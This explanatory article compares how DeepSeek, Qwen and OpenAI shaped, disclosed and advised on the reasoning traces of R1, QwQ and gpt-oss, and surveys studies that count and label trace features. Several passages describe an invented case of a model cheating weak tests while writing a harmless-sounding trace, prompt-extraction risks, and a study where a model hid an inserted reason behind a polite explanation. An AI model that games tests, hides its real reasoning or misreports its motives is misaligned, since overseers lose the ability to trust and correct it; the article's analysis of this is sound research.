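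DeepSeek says safety training taught R1 to refuse some questions on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7%, and DeepSeek says it could have exceeded 70% without that training. These scores measure only R1's answers, and DeepSeek hasn't published a comparison of R1's traces before and after the safety reward.

### Scores at each stage

DeepSeek tested the model after every step and called the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The table lists their AIME scores alongside the measures that affected trace style.

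| Model | Training | Measures affecting trace style | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | Template only | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on cold-start data | Conversational first-person traces in one language | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning | Language reward | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples | Filters and style guide | 78.1% |
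| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning | Language reward, safety reward on the trace | 79.8% |

Dev1 scored almost 19 points lower than R1-Zero, but its more readable traces may not explain the drop, because the two models differ in much more than style. R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while Dev1 had only been trained to imitate a few thousand examples, with no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the cold-start set, which is plausible, since Dev2 recovered 15 points with the language reward switched on.

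Later comparisons have the same problem. Between Dev2 and Dev3, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it on many times more data, with new subjects and new filters. The final R1 scored 1.9 percentage points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, or a little more than half a problem in a set of 30.

On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, the score rose from 46.6% for R1-Zero to 83.3% for R1. DeepSeek attributes this gain to the instruction-following examples in the later stages. The LiveCodeBench score also rose, from 50.0% to 65.9%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 75.8% to 71.5%.

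The GPQA result is the best candidate for lasting harm from the rewriting, but it has other possible explanations. Science and technology questions made up just over 1% of the 800,000 fine-tuning examples, but more than a quarter of the reasoning questions that DeepSeek lists for reinforcement learning. R1 may have done worse in science because its fine-tuning included so little of it.

DeepSeek hasn't reported an experiment that measures how much was lost by making the traces readable. It would have had to run the pipeline twice from the same questions, once with edited cold-start traces and once with R1-Zero's correct traces unedited. Its January claim that designing the cold-start data with "human priors" improved on R1-Zero is hard to assess because so much else changed too. In the later supplement, DeepSeek is more cautious and acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential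 beyond what those human preferences allow.

### How much of R1's voice DeepSeek designed

DeepSeek says in the supplement that its motive for the cold-start style was "primarily product-driven". It believes users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning sounds like first-person thought. It also warns that this style may lead to "unwarranted trust", and that R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence the model acquired on its own.

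This statement is unusually direct for a developer, and it goes against DeepSeek's publicity interests. In January, the company had presented R1-Zero's human-sounding "aha moment" as evidence of the power and beauty of reinforcement learning. Peer review may have prompted the change. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team reduced the anthropomorphic language in its descriptions after reviewers commented, but it doesn't link the warning about trust to any particular comment.

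Kambhampati also told Science News that people have read too much human thought into the models' outputs, an objection that applies to R1-Zero too. Rewarding the final answer credits every token in a successful response, including detours and dead ends, so he thinks it gives no assurance that the model learned a sound process. Readers can more easily mistake R1's traces for a record of thinking because their conversational style sounds like someone thinking aloud.

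The annotators rewrote R1-Zero's traces after it had found the answers, so an edited trace is no longer an exact record of how R1-Zero reached them. But R1 writes its own trace before it answers, in the style it learned, so the editing alone doesn't show whether R1's traces are faithful.

DeepSeek's warning applies to some features of the traces more than others. There is strong evidence that DeepSeek designed R1's use of "I", because the company specified the first person and says that R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero did. R1-Zero already used the word occasionally, and DeepSeek made it the norm. The frequent "I" in R1's traces therefore reflects DeepSeek's choice and isn't evidence that the model spontaneously developed a sense of itself.

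The evidence for "hmm" is more circumstantial. DeepSeek never lists it as a word that annotators should add, but it asked for natural conversation, and all three sample training traces it printed contain "Hmm" and open with "Okay" or "Alright". The mathematics and programming samples came from a model that had already learned from the cold-start data, and DeepSeek then used them to train R1. R1 was therefore trained to imitate the word, whether a person or a model first wrote it.

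R1-Zero had come to use "Wait" often without any edited examples, so the rewriting can't have introduced it. DeepSeek then selected for reflection and verification, which probably helped preserve the word and may have made it more common. In the printed samples, it occurs seven times in the mathematics and programming traces and never leads to a change in the solution, which suggests that it could become a mannerism. In the most substantial case, "Wait, that seems too simplified" introduces a check of five earlier steps, all of which turn out to be fine. Three samples chosen by DeepSeek can't show how often this happened across the whole set.

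R1's style may also have come from OpenAI's models. In early 2025, media outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from their company's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed to copy. His argument addresses R1's ability but not its style, because a developer could reach the same scores with or without borrowing another model's tone. On style, outsiders have only DeepSeek's denial and its description of the annotators' work.

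DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples and released them without further reinforcement learning. These models learned the short paragraphs, the "I" and the "hmm" purely by imitating those examples. Anyone who studies one of them as a convenient substitute for R1 is therefore studying a style that DeepSeek had already filtered and partly rewritten.

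## What the releases of QwQ and gpt-oss said about their traces

Qwen and OpenAI disclosed much less than DeepSeek about how their open models learned to write as they do. In their release documents, neither company included the fine-tuning examples or explained who wrote them. The documents do contain warnings about the traces and some samples. Qwen printed raw traces in its launch posts as a selling point, while OpenAI told developers not to show gpt-oss's traces to users.

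### Qwen's warnings about the preview

Qwen's model card for QwQ-32B-Preview lists four limitations, two of which concern how the model writes. The model "may mix languages or switch between them unexpectedly", and it may reason in circles, producing long responses that never reach an answer. The other two are a need for better safety measures and weaker performance on common sense and nuanced language.

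Qwen didn't explain what caused the language mixing or the loops, or say how often they occurred. Willison encountered the language mixing almost at once. When he ran the preview on his own computer using Ollama, a program for running open models, it answered an English prompt in Chinese.

In its launch post for QwQ, Qwen presented the model's self-doubt as a virtue. It compared QwQ to a student of philosophy who approaches every problem with "genuine wonder and doubt", and conceded that the model's thoughts "sometimes wander". Qwen didn't say in the post whether it had trained the model to write that way.

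Unlike R1-Zero, the preview started from a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The sample code on its model card also includes the instruction to "think step-by-step". Some of the preview's habits may therefore come from ordinary chatbot training.

### The preview's trace on a puzzle

The QwQ launch post includes a complete sample in which the model has to add one pair of parentheses to 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 so that it equals 479. The model begins "Let's tackle this problem step by step" and works out that the expression equals 141 without parentheses. It then tries one placement after another. The twentieth attempt, counting repeats, is 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9, which is correct.

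The sample also shows the circular reasoning that Qwen warned about. The model works through 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9) three times and gets 275 each time. It rejects one expression for using more than one pair of parentheses, then a few attempts later fully calculates another with two pairs. Qwen chose this trace for a showcase, so it apparently didn't mind readers seeing the detours.

"Wait" appears seven times, with several uses that a count of the word would not distinguish. The model uses it twice when it notices that it has already tried an expression, and once to introduce the objection about extra parentheses. Two more uses begin unproductive speculation, such as whether parentheses could create a negative number, and another begins a suggestion just before the successful attempt. The last, "Wait a minute, that's exactly 479!", comes before a check of the right answer.

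No tag separates the reasoning from the answer in this sample. The text continues into a "Final Answer" heading and a boxed equation, so anyone comparing the preview's traces with R1's has to decide where the trace ends.

### What Qwen disclosed about QwQ-32B

Qwen said it trained the full QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, with two stages of reinforcement learning, starting from a "cold-start checkpoint". In the first stage, a program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and a server ran the model's code against test cases. The second stage was shorter and aimed at general abilities such as following instructions, using rule-based checks and a general reward model.

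Alibaba (2025) reports that it built this version on Qwen2.5-32B, and Qwen's model card also lists that model, not the chat version used for the preview. The cold-start checkpoint was presumably Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on example traces, since Qwen uses the same term for DeepSeek's method and the card lists supervised fine-tuning. But Qwen doesn't say where the examples came from, whether anyone edited them, or what pronouns and tone they used.

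Qwen also doesn't say whether the general reward model read the trace. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only R1's final answer. If Qwen's reward model scored the whole response, QwQ-32B's traces could have become more agreeable because the model gave higher scores to agreeable traces. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of QwQ-32B's habits were designed, as they partly can for R1.

### Settings that change the text

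In the QwQ-32B model card, Qwen advises developers to start each response with an opening thinking tag, because the model may otherwise leave the trace empty and give a worse answer. Qwen also recommends sampling at a temperature of 0.6 instead of always picking the most likely token, which can cause endless repetition.

A further setting, the presence penalty, reduces repetition but can cause language mixing. It lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the response:

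z′ = z − α if the token has appeared, and z′ = z if it hasn't

Here z is the score the model gives a token and α is the penalty, which Qwen suggests setting between 0 and 2. At a temperature of 1, the penalty multiplies the odds of picking an already used token over an unused one by e^(−α), or about 0.135 when α is 2.

Suppose the model gives "so" a 99% probability of being the next word and its Chinese equivalent, "所以", 1%. If "so" has already appeared and "所以" hasn't, the penalty cuts the odds from 99:1 to about 13:1, and the Chinese word's probability rises to about 7%. In a long English trace, most common English words have already appeared, so the penalty applies to them but not to their Chinese equivalents.

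Qwen doesn't explain why the penalty has this effect, but it is unsurprising given how the penalty is calculated. A mixed-language trace from QwQ-32B therefore isn't always evidence about training, because the person running the model may have caused the mixing by using the penalty to stop loops.

### Traces printed for readers

Qwen went furthest in showing traces to the public in its post about QwQ-Max-Preview, which is introduced as "a blog created by QwQ-Max-Preview". Qwen had the model write the introduction and the section on future work, and printed the raw trace above each. In both traces, the model plans a piece of writing and never uses "wait" or "hmm". Such words are more useful in a task like the puzzle, where the model had to search for an answer and discard failed attempts.

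The second trace opens with full sentences about what the user wants, then turns into clipped notes such as "Target audience: developers, researchers, hobbyists."

Both also reveal the request behind the finished text. Someone at Qwen asked for a concise introduction "without explanations" and supplied the plans for an app and smaller models. Qwen chose to publish this, and none of it is sensitive, but a business that gives a model confidential instructions could expose them in the same way, a risk OpenAI cites in its advice on gpt-oss.

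### How gpt-oss separates its messages

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called harmony, in which a response can consist of several messages. The model labels each message with one of three channels, which OpenAI describes in its guide to the format.

| Channel | What the model writes there | Meant for the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The trace, and usually calls to the built-in web browser and Python tools | No |
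| Commentary | Usually calls to functions that the developer has supplied, and occasionally a short plan before several calls | Only the plan |
| Final | The answer | Yes |

For a simple question, the model writes an analysis message and then a final one. Tools make the process longer, because the model can stop partway through its reasoning, wait for a result and continue. OpenAI's example is a question about the weather in San Francisco:

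1. The developer's instructions describe a function called get_current_weather, and the user asks the question.
2. The model writes "Need to use function get_current_weather." in the analysis channel.
3. It writes a message in the commentary channel, addressed to the function, with the city as its input. Then it stops.
4. The developer's software runs the function and adds the result, sunny and 20 degrees, to the conversation.
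5. The developer sends everything back to the model, including the analysis message, and the model either reasons further or writes the final answer.

OpenAI usually advises developers to drop old traces, but not while the model is still working through tool calls. During that time, the developer has to keep every analysis message written since the last final answer, or the model would lose the reasoning that led to the call. Once the model has written a new final answer, the developer drops those messages before the next turn but can keep the function calls.

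In OpenAI's arithmetic example, a user asks for 2 + 2 and then for 9 / 2. With the second question, the model receives the first question and its answer but not the trace between them. Under the same rule, a gpt-oss model couldn't supply the two leftover numbers in Moonshot's random-number example.

The model is instructed to use the Python tool for "internal reasoning", so gpt-oss's analysis channel can contain program code and search queries as well as prose, and anyone counting words has to separate them. Developers can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which changes the average length of the trace, so two studies of the same model could describe quite different traces if they used different settings. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b's score on the 2025 AIME without tools rose from 50.4% at low effort to 92.5% at high.

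### What the gpt-oss samples look like

The traces in OpenAI's documentation are very short. For 2 + 2, the trace reads 'User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer.' In an example about the weather in Tokyo, the trace restates the question and adds "We need to use get_current_weather tool."

These lines illustrate the format, and examples written to explain software aren't reliable evidence of how a model writes. OpenAI introduces the arithmetic example with "might look like this", and someone may have written or shortened it by hand. Another placeholder, in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, begins "The user asked me to think", which is a full clause with a first-person pronoun.

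The sample in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* is better evidence because OpenAI presents it, with cuts, as a demonstration of the model at work. The model searches the web for details of gpt-oss-120b itself. When the first results don't help, it writes "Let's expand search." and adds that a blog post may have leaked the details. It calls the browsing tool another 27 times, finds an article, and ends with "Now produce final answer accordingly."

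The table compares these samples with Qwen's on the six features of trace style.

| Feature | QwQ-32B-Preview, puzzle | QwQ-Max-Preview, blog post | gpt-oss samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Mostly "I", with "let's" and one "we" | "I" and "me", later often no subject | "We" and "let's", often no subject |
| Register | Chatty ("Okay, first things first") | Chatty at the start and end, with notes between | Terse instructions and notes |
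| Language | English | English | English |
| Compression | Low, with every sum written out | Moderate | High, with missing subjects and articles |
| Words of hesitation | Seven "wait", three "alternatively", two "hmm" | "Maybe" and "probably" | "Possibly" and "maybe" |
| Addressee | No mention of a user | "The user" | "User", without "the" |

The gpt-oss samples look more like someone's notes than like a person thinking aloud. That fits the preliminary finding by Marjanović and colleagues that gpt-oss reasons very differently from R1. But the columns also differ in task, and a puzzle calls for more backtracking than a weather lookup, so some of the contrast in hesitation might disappear if all the models worked on the same problem. The contrast in grammar is harder to explain by task, because the browsing sample is still clipped even though it involves a long search with several failures.

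None of the samples shows a model reciting a safety policy, which is unsurprising because requests involving sums, the weather and a web search give it no reason to consider whether it may answer. Finding out whether gpt-oss discusses policy in its traces would require running it on borderline requests.

### What "no direct optimization pressure" covers

OpenAI says in the gpt-oss model card that it "decided not to put any direct optimization pressure" on the traces of either model. It had found that reading a model's trace can help detect misbehavior, but that if training penalizes "bad thoughts" in the trace, the model can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway.

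Suppose a model has to write a sorting function, and the tests check only one list. Its trace reads "Tests use one list. Just return that list sorted." If training penalizes that wording but the tests still reward the trick, the model may learn to write "I will implement the function carefully" and submit the same cheat, with no warning in the trace.

OpenAI's statement doesn't rule out all influence on the traces. Rewarding correct results still changes the trace indirectly, as it did for R1-Zero. OpenAI also says in the launch post that it used a supervised fine-tuning stage, partly to teach the models to reason before answering. It doesn't describe the examples used in that stage, but if they included traces, gpt-oss learned to imitate their style.

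The safety training may also have shaped the traces. OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method it introduced in 2024 in which a model learns the text of safety rules and practices reasoning about them before it answers. A model trained this way might well mention policy in its trace because its training examples did. That would be compatible with OpenAI's statement if "direct optimization pressure", which the model card doesn't define, refers only to rewards or penalties based on the trace.

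OpenAI's statement rules out a reward for writing in a clipped style. A clipped "We need to" in a gpt-oss trace could still have arisen during reinforcement learning, or it could have come from the fine-tuning examples and may then have become more common.

### Advice against showing the raw trace

OpenAI gives developers two main reasons not to show raw traces to their users. The traces may contain harmful content, and they may reveal information developers meant to keep private, such as the rules in their instructions to the model.

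The first reason follows from the decision not to restrict the traces. OpenAI warns that the traces don't meet the safety standards it applied to final answers, and that they can contain made-up content, as well as language that doesn't follow its safety policies. For instance, a model might write out part of a dangerous procedure in its trace while deciding to refuse. The final answer would be safe, but a user who could see the trace could still read that part of the procedure.

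The second reason applies even when the trace is harmless. In an invented example, a shop tells its assistant never to mention the discount code SPRING20 unless a customer threatens to cancel. A customer asks for a discount. The trace reads "Developer says no SPRING20 unless user threatens to cancel. User hasn't. Refuse." and the final answer is a polite refusal. Anyone who reads the trace learns both the code and how to get it.

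Gpt-oss isn't especially good at protecting such instructions even when its trace is hidden. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could extract the exact system message, which sits above the developer's instructions in the format. Gpt-oss-120b scored 83.2%, compared with 99.3% for the closed o4-mini, with higher scores meaning better protection. Showing the trace would add an easier way to get the same text.

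OpenAI recommends replacing the raw trace with a summary like the ones it shows in ChatGPT, where a separate model reviews the content and blocks anything harmful. In the model card, OpenAI also accepts filtering or moderation.

The software conventions leave this job to the developer. OpenAI asks companies that host gpt-oss through one common interface to return the raw trace unless the developer's request excludes it. OpenAI added separate fields for the trace and its summary to another interface, so an application can display the summary and keep the trace for research or monitoring.

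OpenAI recommends against showing users the raw traces for safety reasons, but it doesn't present this guidance as a condition of the models' licence or the separate usage policy. It released the weights under Apache 2.0, which lets people use, modify and redistribute the models and has no rule about displaying their output.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's trace but released these

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had decided to hide the raw trace from users after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. It argued that monitoring would work only if the model could express its reasoning freely, so OpenAI wouldn't train the trace to comply with policy or please users. It also didn't want users to see an unaligned trace. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it had taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from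 the trace in its answer.

OpenAI's argument about monitoring is much the same for gpt-oss. In both cases it prefers a trace that training hasn't cleaned up and then tries to keep that trace from ordinary users. But competition is no longer a reason to hide the traces, because OpenAI released the weights and anyone can collect gpt-oss's traces and train another model on them.

The gpt-oss release therefore weakens the explanation that OpenAI hides its closed models' raw traces only because they may contain harmful content. If that were the only problem, OpenAI could give developers those traces too, with the same advice to filter them. Instead, OpenAI says in the gpt-oss guide that its hosted models won't offer raw traces "for the time being". Competition is an obvious remaining reason. Another is that a stronger model's traces could contain more dangerous information, which OpenAI may not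 trust every developer to filter.

DeepSeek made the opposite choice and shaped R1's traces for readers. Users could then read a trace directly, without waiting for a second model to summarize it. They could also look for the step where a calculation went wrong, which a summary might leave out.

The drawback of DeepSeek's policy is that a reader learns less about the model from the way it writes. OpenAI's finding about hidden misbehavior applies much more to R1's safety reward, which covered the trace, than to the conversational rewriting, because rewarding harmless traces could lead a model to conceal a plan, while changing "we" to "I" in the examples would not.

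OpenAI's policy keeps more of that information but produces text that OpenAI itself says is unfit for users. It also depends on developers doing extra work. A small company may not want to pay for a summarizer, and if it shows the raw trace instead, its users get the least filtered text of all. If it does use a summarizer, its users read another model's prose and have to trust that the summary omits nothing important.

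OpenAI's approach is better for studying trace style, provided its account of the training is accurate. DeepSeek's is easier to defend as a way to build a chatbot. Qwen's is harder to classify, because Qwen showed its traces freely but didn't say how much it had shaped them.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

Anyone can test some of what these companies wrote, for example by running QwQ-32B with a high presence penalty and looking for Chinese words, or by giving gpt-oss a secret instruction and checking whether it appears in the analysis channel.

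The weights don't contain a record of the rewards, however. If gpt-oss never wrote an alarming trace, OpenAI might have penalized such traces, the fine-tuning examples might have contained none, or the test questions might have been too mild. An alarming trace wouldn't prove OpenAI's statement either, since a penalty can be weak or fail. Qwen's account of its two training stages can't be verified from the weights either, and it leaves out the details that matter most for style.

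The gpt-oss model card says that the reinforcement learning techniques were "similar" to those used for o3, while the launch post calls the whole process after pretraining "similar" to o4-mini's. Both can be true, but neither document lists the differences, so the comparison with OpenAI's closed models is imprecise. A change in the fine-tuning examples alone could give two models different styles.

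An outside review of the rewards and fine-tuning examples behind the traces could answer more questions than the documents do, but the gpt-oss model card doesn't mention one. OpenAI did seek outside review of a different part of the release. It gave METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang non-public details of how it had tried to fine-tune the model for dangerous uses. They submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

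## What counts and annotations of published traces show

Outsiders can label the steps in a model's trace and count its words, even though they can't inspect the rewards and examples that shaped it. In the most detailed study of this kind, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and colleagues read R1's traces by hand and sorted the recurring patterns into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Typical wording |
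|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | The model restates the task | "I need to find ..." |
| Bloom cycle | It splits the problem into parts and reaches a first answer | "Hm, let me verify that..." |
| Reconstruction cycles | It reconsiders something from the bloom cycle, often several times | "Wait", "Alternatively" |
| Final decision | It settles on an answer | "I think I'm confident now..." |

They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 400 traces using written rules and human-labeled examples, and inspected the results themselves. The sample contained 100 traces from each of four tasks: mathematics, questions paired with a correct, false or irrelevant passage, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests.

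R1 used about the same number of tokens to define the problem in every task. The tasks differed mainly in how long reconstruction lasted. The bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to get shorter, though a longer one appeared roughly every five cycles, with a lot of variation.

### Going over the same ground

One of the annotated traces answers a grade-school question about how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 gets 3 in the bloom cycle. It then reconsiders the meaning of "half that much" three times, starting with "Wait", "But, hold on" and "Alternatively", and gets 3 each time. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination.

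Reconsidering can also lead the model away from a correct answer. In another trace, R1 counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them want to sit together. It first gets the correct answer, 720. In a later cycle it fixes one person's seat and gets 240. It returns to 240 in cycle 13, and in cycle 20 it gets 480.

Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination in two ways. One is the share of five-word sequences in a trace that are repeats. The invented text "half of two is one wait half of two is one" has 11 words and therefore seven overlapping five-word sequences, the last of which repeats the first. The other measure is lexical diversity:

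H_norm = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here p(w) is the word w's share of the text, and N is the total number of words. The score is 1 if every word is different. The invented text scores about 0.74, because five of its six distinct words appear twice.

Repetition rose and diversity fell as mathematics problems got harder. Repetition also varied widely between tasks, and those with long reconstruction stages weren't always the most repetitive, so length alone doesn't explain it. The measure doesn't count rephrased repeats. If the second half of the invented text read "two halved gives one", the model would have redone the check without repeating any five-word sequence.

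### Longer traces and wrong answers

R1's longest traces were often wrong. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On average, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then fell. Comparing traces of the same problem matters because the hardest problems could otherwise account for both the long traces and the wrong answers.

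They found the same pattern in multiplication, using 40 pairs of numbers for each size and six traces per pair. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed above 12 digits, regardless of trace length. Between seven and 11 digits, accuracy was highest for traces of medium length.

The extra text may not have caused the mistakes. A model that has taken a wrong approach may keep writing because nothing it tries works. Marjanović and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they also found traces in which R1 reached the right answer, wrongly rejected it and gave another.

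Cutting traces short on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, was a more direct test of whether the extra text helped. Without a limit, R1 averaged 1,388 tokens per problem. Cutting its output nearly in half didn't substantially reduce accuracy, so R1 didn't need much of its rechecking on easy problems.

### How gpt-oss and other open models differ

Marjanović and colleagues also compared R1 with Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3's traces had the same four stages as R1's, with plenty of "wait" and "hmm", while gpt-oss's were much shorter and lacked the repeated reconstruction. However, the one gpt-oss example they print consists of neatly formatted equations and a boxed result, which looks more like a final answer than like the clipped notes in OpenAI's own samples. If some of their gpt-oss text came from final answers, the comparison would exaggerate the difference.

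*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) labels the steps in traces that R1 and gpt-oss-120b wrote as training data for other models. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed an idea and 62.0% deduced something, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in gpt-oss's. R1 followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, while gpt-oss did so 34% of the time. R1 therefore more often listed several approaches before pursuing one, which would naturally produce more sentences starting with "alternatively" or "maybe".

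These studies chose their categories in advance. In *Your thoughts tell who you are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model derive them from the traces. It read traces from two models, identified only by code names, on the same question and described how they differed. It then marked those features in other traces, and a simple classifier used the marks to predict which model had written each one. When the classifier was wrong, the language model looked for more features.

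Chen and colleagues applied this method to 24,444 traces from 12 open models. The classifier was right 80–100% of the time when the two models differed substantially in size, base model or specialty. It was less accurate for models that shared a base, such as QwQ-32B and a Qwen model distilled from R1, so the base model seems to affect how a model reasons. The researchers caution that they can't say what caused the differences in reasoning, because the models also differed in other ways.

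Most of the features concern reasoning habits rather than wording, but some are visible in the text. Seed-Coder-8B, whose developers trained its reasoning only on coding data, wrote Python functions in 20% of its traces on MATH problems. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning in 2% of its traces, and only to read diagrams given as code in the questions.

### "Wait" across models, tasks and settings

Kou and colleagues made the broadest count of a single word, across 120 models and training checkpoints. The table shows some of their rates on MATH problems, including one for Qwen3.8-27B, from the newest generation they tested.

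| Model | "Wait" per thousand tokens |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.93 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.56 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.91 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 0.2 |

The low figure for Qwen3.8-27B suggests that newer models may use "wait" less, but one model can't establish a trend. The four small Qwen3.5 models don't establish one either, because training after the base stage made the word rarer in the two smallest and more common in the two larger ones.

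The rates also depend on the task. The version of OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model wrote "wait" 17.1 times per thousand tokens on GSM8K but 7.4 times on the much harder 2024 AIME. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that Kou and colleagues gave with worked examples in the prompt, it wrote the word 0.22 times per thousand tokens.

Settings can matter even more. On the MATH problems, the same model wrote "wait" about 12 times per thousand tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, where 29% of responses hit the length limit. Small gaps between models in the table therefore mean little, and Kou and colleagues compare rates only within a series of checkpoints run with the same settings.

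Pronoun counts are much scarcer, and nobody seems to have published comparable ones for R1, QwQ and gpt-oss. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) describes a case-insensitive search of traces for "I", "me", "my" and "mine", and for "we", "us", "our" and "ours". In mathematics or code, this search would count the imaginary number i and the loop variable i as first-person pronouns. It would also miss "let's", which is common in the traces of both R1 and gpt-oss.

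### What word lists and judges get wrong

A list of hesitation words works best on models like those used to build it. *TrigReason* (2026) built its list from 960 traces on AIME problems by two very small models, a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distill and Qwen3-0.6B. QwQ-32B flagged hesitant steps, and the researchers extracted frequent phrases from those steps and removed unsuitable ones by hand. Such a list may not transfer to other models. The Nemotron model in the table, for example, hardly ever writes "wait", but it starts sentences with "but" 98 times per thousand tokens and with "perhaps" 28 times.

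The same word can also have different functions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts an R1 distill's sentences into types without labels chosen in advance. "Maybe" and "alternatively" appear in one type, made up of sentences that explore what would follow from an assumption. A keyword list would count those sentences as doubt, though a confident person might also begin a new approach with "alternatively". *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) documents a similar error in human speech, where a keyword list classified a sentence that opened with "I think" as emphatic because it contained "everyone".

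Language counts have the same weakness. When Marjanović and colleagues hid a fact in a 120,000-token text, R1's output sometimes became incoherent. One trace stopped in the middle of an English sentence and continued with a Chinese tutorial on a programming technique. A program would count that as language mixing, although the Chinese text was unrelated to the question.

Using a language model as the judge can fix some of these errors and introduce others. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 without knowing which were written before reinforcement learning and which after. The experts' labels showed the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels showed it falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's showed it rising from 1.5% to 12.9%. The first model's labels still agreed fairly well with the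 experts' overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Studies that rely on a single judge could therefore get a trend backwards even after checking the judge's labels against people's.

### Who is speaking in a trace

The table below codes one short published excerpt from each of six models. The coding is illustrative, since the excerpts come from different tasks and a single line can't represent a model.

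| Model | Excerpt | Pronouns | Register | Language | Compression | Hesitation | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." | "I" | Chatty | English | Low | Three "wait" | Unclear |
| R1 | "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems, but I'll take it slowly." | "I" | Chatty | English | Low | States doubt without a listed word | None |
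| QwQ-32B-Preview | "Wait a minute, that's exactly 479!" | None | Chatty | English | Low | "Wait", on finding the answer | None |
| gpt-oss | "Now produce final answer accordingly." | None | Terse | English | High | None | None |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I need to output answer with no extra words." | "I" | Plain | English | Moderate | None | None, but cites a rule |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | "473, 921, 235, 215, 222" | None | Not codable | Numerals only | High | None | Not codable |

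The Kimi K3 line comes from a random-number example that Moonshot uses to explain a feature to developers, so it is very weak evidence of how the model usually writes.

The R1 line comes from the trace about the robe, which never mentions a user. It sounds like a nervous student, which is absurd as a description of R1, because R1 solves about 80% of AIME problems and this question requires adding 2 and 1. The "I" is better understood as a solver's voice that the model learned from text, including the first-person examples that DeepSeek commissioned, than as a report on R1's abilities.

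In other tasks, R1's traces sound more like the assistant users meet. When asked why a user thinks the snooze button was invented, R1 refers to "the user" and concludes that the remark treats the button as a challenge rather than a convenience. When a passage wrongly places Oslo on the Arctic Circle, R1 notes the mistake and then writes "I have to go with what's written there." This wording expresses a duty to follow the request, which is absent from the robe trace, where R1 sounds like a student.

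Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the clearest example of a model whose traces keep returning to rules. When asked what a piece of code will output, it repeatedly quotes the instructions and checks that its answer is in the required format. Chen and colleagues found that it spent significantly more steps on this than AceReason, which is about as accurate. They attribute the habit to training, which rewards a correct answer only if a program can find it in the response. A trace that keeps citing rules may therefore reflect how a developer graded answers, and the rules need not concern safety.

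Two experiments suggest that the speaker in the trace can differ from the speaker in the answer. Chen and colleagues told open models to begin their reasoning with "I am a large language model." None did so reliably, and the Qwen3 models often put the sentence at the start of the final answer instead. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted into a trace a hostile first-person reason for leaving Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents. When asked about the omission, the model didn't mention that reason and politely explained that the list emphasized other themes. Because the researchers wrote the inserted text, the test doesn't show how often the two speakers conflict in ordinary use.

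### One voice or several

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that a trace contains several speakers. They collected traces from QwQ-32B and an updated version of R1 on 8,262 problems, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label conversational behavior, such as asking and answering questions or switching perspective. Its labels agreed substantially with a human rater's (average correlation 0.756).

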